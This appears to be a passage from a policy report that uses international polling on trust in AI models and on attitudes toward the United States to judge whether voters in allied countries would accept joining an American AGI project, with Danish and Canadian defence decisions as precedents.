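The consultancy Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about AI models. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, people trusted models from their own country most. Among foreign models, Japanese ones had the highest net trust score, at +22, followed by American ones at +16. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports a score of −8 for Chinese models. Most people who said they distrusted American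 models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

Use of AI products has grown while trust in the United States has fallen. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people using an AI system every week rose from 18 to 34 per cent in a year, and that ChatGPT was by far the most popular. In a survey described by the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 62 per cent would accept short-term disadvantages for the sake of digital independence, but only 34 per cent had ever deliberately chosen a European digital product.

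People who use American chatbots may still be sincerely concerned about dependence. A chatbot is often free, and a user can leave it in a minute, so using one involves little of the dependence that worries people about hospitals or armies. The use of these chatbots suggests that voters would let a government buy American AI, but they might judge a treaty that bound their country to an American project for decades quite differently.

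Some users judge a model separately from where it runs. In a 2025 survey of AI users described in Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*, 87 per cent of EU respondents were open to using Chinese models, but more than half of all EU respondents would use them only on infrastructure outside China. AI users are not typical voters, but their answers suggest that hosting an American model in Europe could address some of the public's objections.

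### What voters might think of an American AGI project

No pollster is known to have asked people in allied countries whether they would accept a minority share in an American AGI project. The nearest question, about the alliance in general, comes from YouGov (2026), which interviewed 8,441 people in six European countries in January. It asked whether preserving the alliance was more important, even if Europe had to compromise on some of its independence and values, or whether independence was more important, even if the alliance ended.

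| Country | Preserve the alliance | Preserve independence | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| Germany | 34% | 45% | 21% |
| Spain | 32% | 48% | 20% |
| Britain | 30% | 44% | 25% |
| Italy | 29% | 45% | 26% |
| Denmark | 27% | 55% | 18% |

The French public is the most evenly divided, although its government has pushed hardest for autonomy. The British public leans towards independence, while its government leans towards Washington. British opinion moved quickly. The first British interviews took place on 15 and 16 January, just before Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland. When YouGov repeated the question soon afterwards, support for independence had risen to 53 per cent and support for the alliance had fallen to 23 per cent. The result of a referendum or parliamentary vote on joining an AGI project could therefore depend on the American president's statements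 in the days before it.

YouGov also asked what Europeans would do to stay on good terms with Washington. More than half of the British, French, Germans and Danes were willing to raise their own country's military spending, but no more than 22 per cent in any of the six countries would cover the cost of American forces in Europe. Voters might similarly prefer paying for AGI data centres at home to sending the money to America. Only 16 to 27 per cent would change European trade policy towards other countries to suit the United States, so requiring members to match American export controls on China could be unpopular.

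Support would also depend on whether people thought the Americans were worth joining. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports a Public First poll in which majorities in Britain, France and Canada named China as the leading AI power. Only 23 per cent of Germans named the United States, though a majority in Japan did. China does not have the best models, but a voter who thinks it leads would put a low value on access to American AGI, the *A* in the first section's formula.

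Other voters may object to building AGI with anyone. Public First found that majorities in nearly every country it polled supported a pause in AI development, and the Lowy Institute (2026) found that 64 per cent of Australians think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. Some of these voters might accept a partnership that gave their government a say over safety. In the Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 37 per cent across 25 countries trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 53 per cent trusted the EU.

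In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was the most common single answer. Among those who chose some form of oversight, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies, ahead of the US government alone.

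Many respondents who wanted American leadership in AI were also open to sharing control. For each extra point out of ten that respondents gave to the importance of leading in AI, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 18 per cent, and the odds of choosing the US government rose by about 26 per cent. The question left open who would hold the majority in a partnership, so the answers do not show whether Americans would accept an allied veto.

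A better survey would describe the project to respondents while randomly varying its cost, the allies' votes, the location of the data centres and the American president. Differences in the answers would show which of these mattered.

### How far opinion binds governments

Denmark's order for more F-35s in October 2025 shows that a government can work with Washington despite public opposition to the United States. By November, 70 per cent of Danes had an unfavourable view of the country, according to YouGov. The following May, Kobzová and Zerka found that Poland was the only one of the 15 countries they surveyed where most people supported buying more American weapons. Denmark already flew the F-35, though, and few voters would have felt the difference if the government had bought something else.

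In February 2005 Canada refused an American invitation to join a missile defence system for North America. Paul Martin had spoken in favour of joining before he became prime minister, but after the 2004 election he led a minority government, and the plan was unpopular, especially in Quebec. Six months before the refusal, Canada had agreed that its joint air defence command with the United States could pass missile warnings to the new system. It kept this practical cooperation, which few people noticed, while declining the more visible formal membership. Refusing also gave up little protection, because the United States was going to build the system anyway. A government that expected to get American AGI as a customer could similarly decide that it would lose little by refusing partnership.

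Most technology policy attracts very little public attention. Fundación Telefónica's *Digital Sovereignty in Europe 2026* (2026) found that only 29 per cent of Spaniards had heard of digital sovereignty. Scott reports that 89 per cent of French people had heard little or nothing about their government's plan to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French service. According to Kobzová and Zerka, Europeans worry most about a new economic crisis. In Eurobarometer, 79 per cent of people ranked digital policy as a top EU priority, but the interviewers had raised the subject.

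This leaves ministers fairly free to sign cloud contracts and arrange early access to models. They would be less free to join an AGI project that cost tens of billions and threatened people's jobs, because voters would notice it. Denmark's experience also suggests that an obscure dependence can quickly become a public issue. Johan Linåker, a Swedish researcher quoted by Trindade Pereira, links Danes' unusual interest in digital sovereignty to the American threats against Greenland, which had nothing to do with software.
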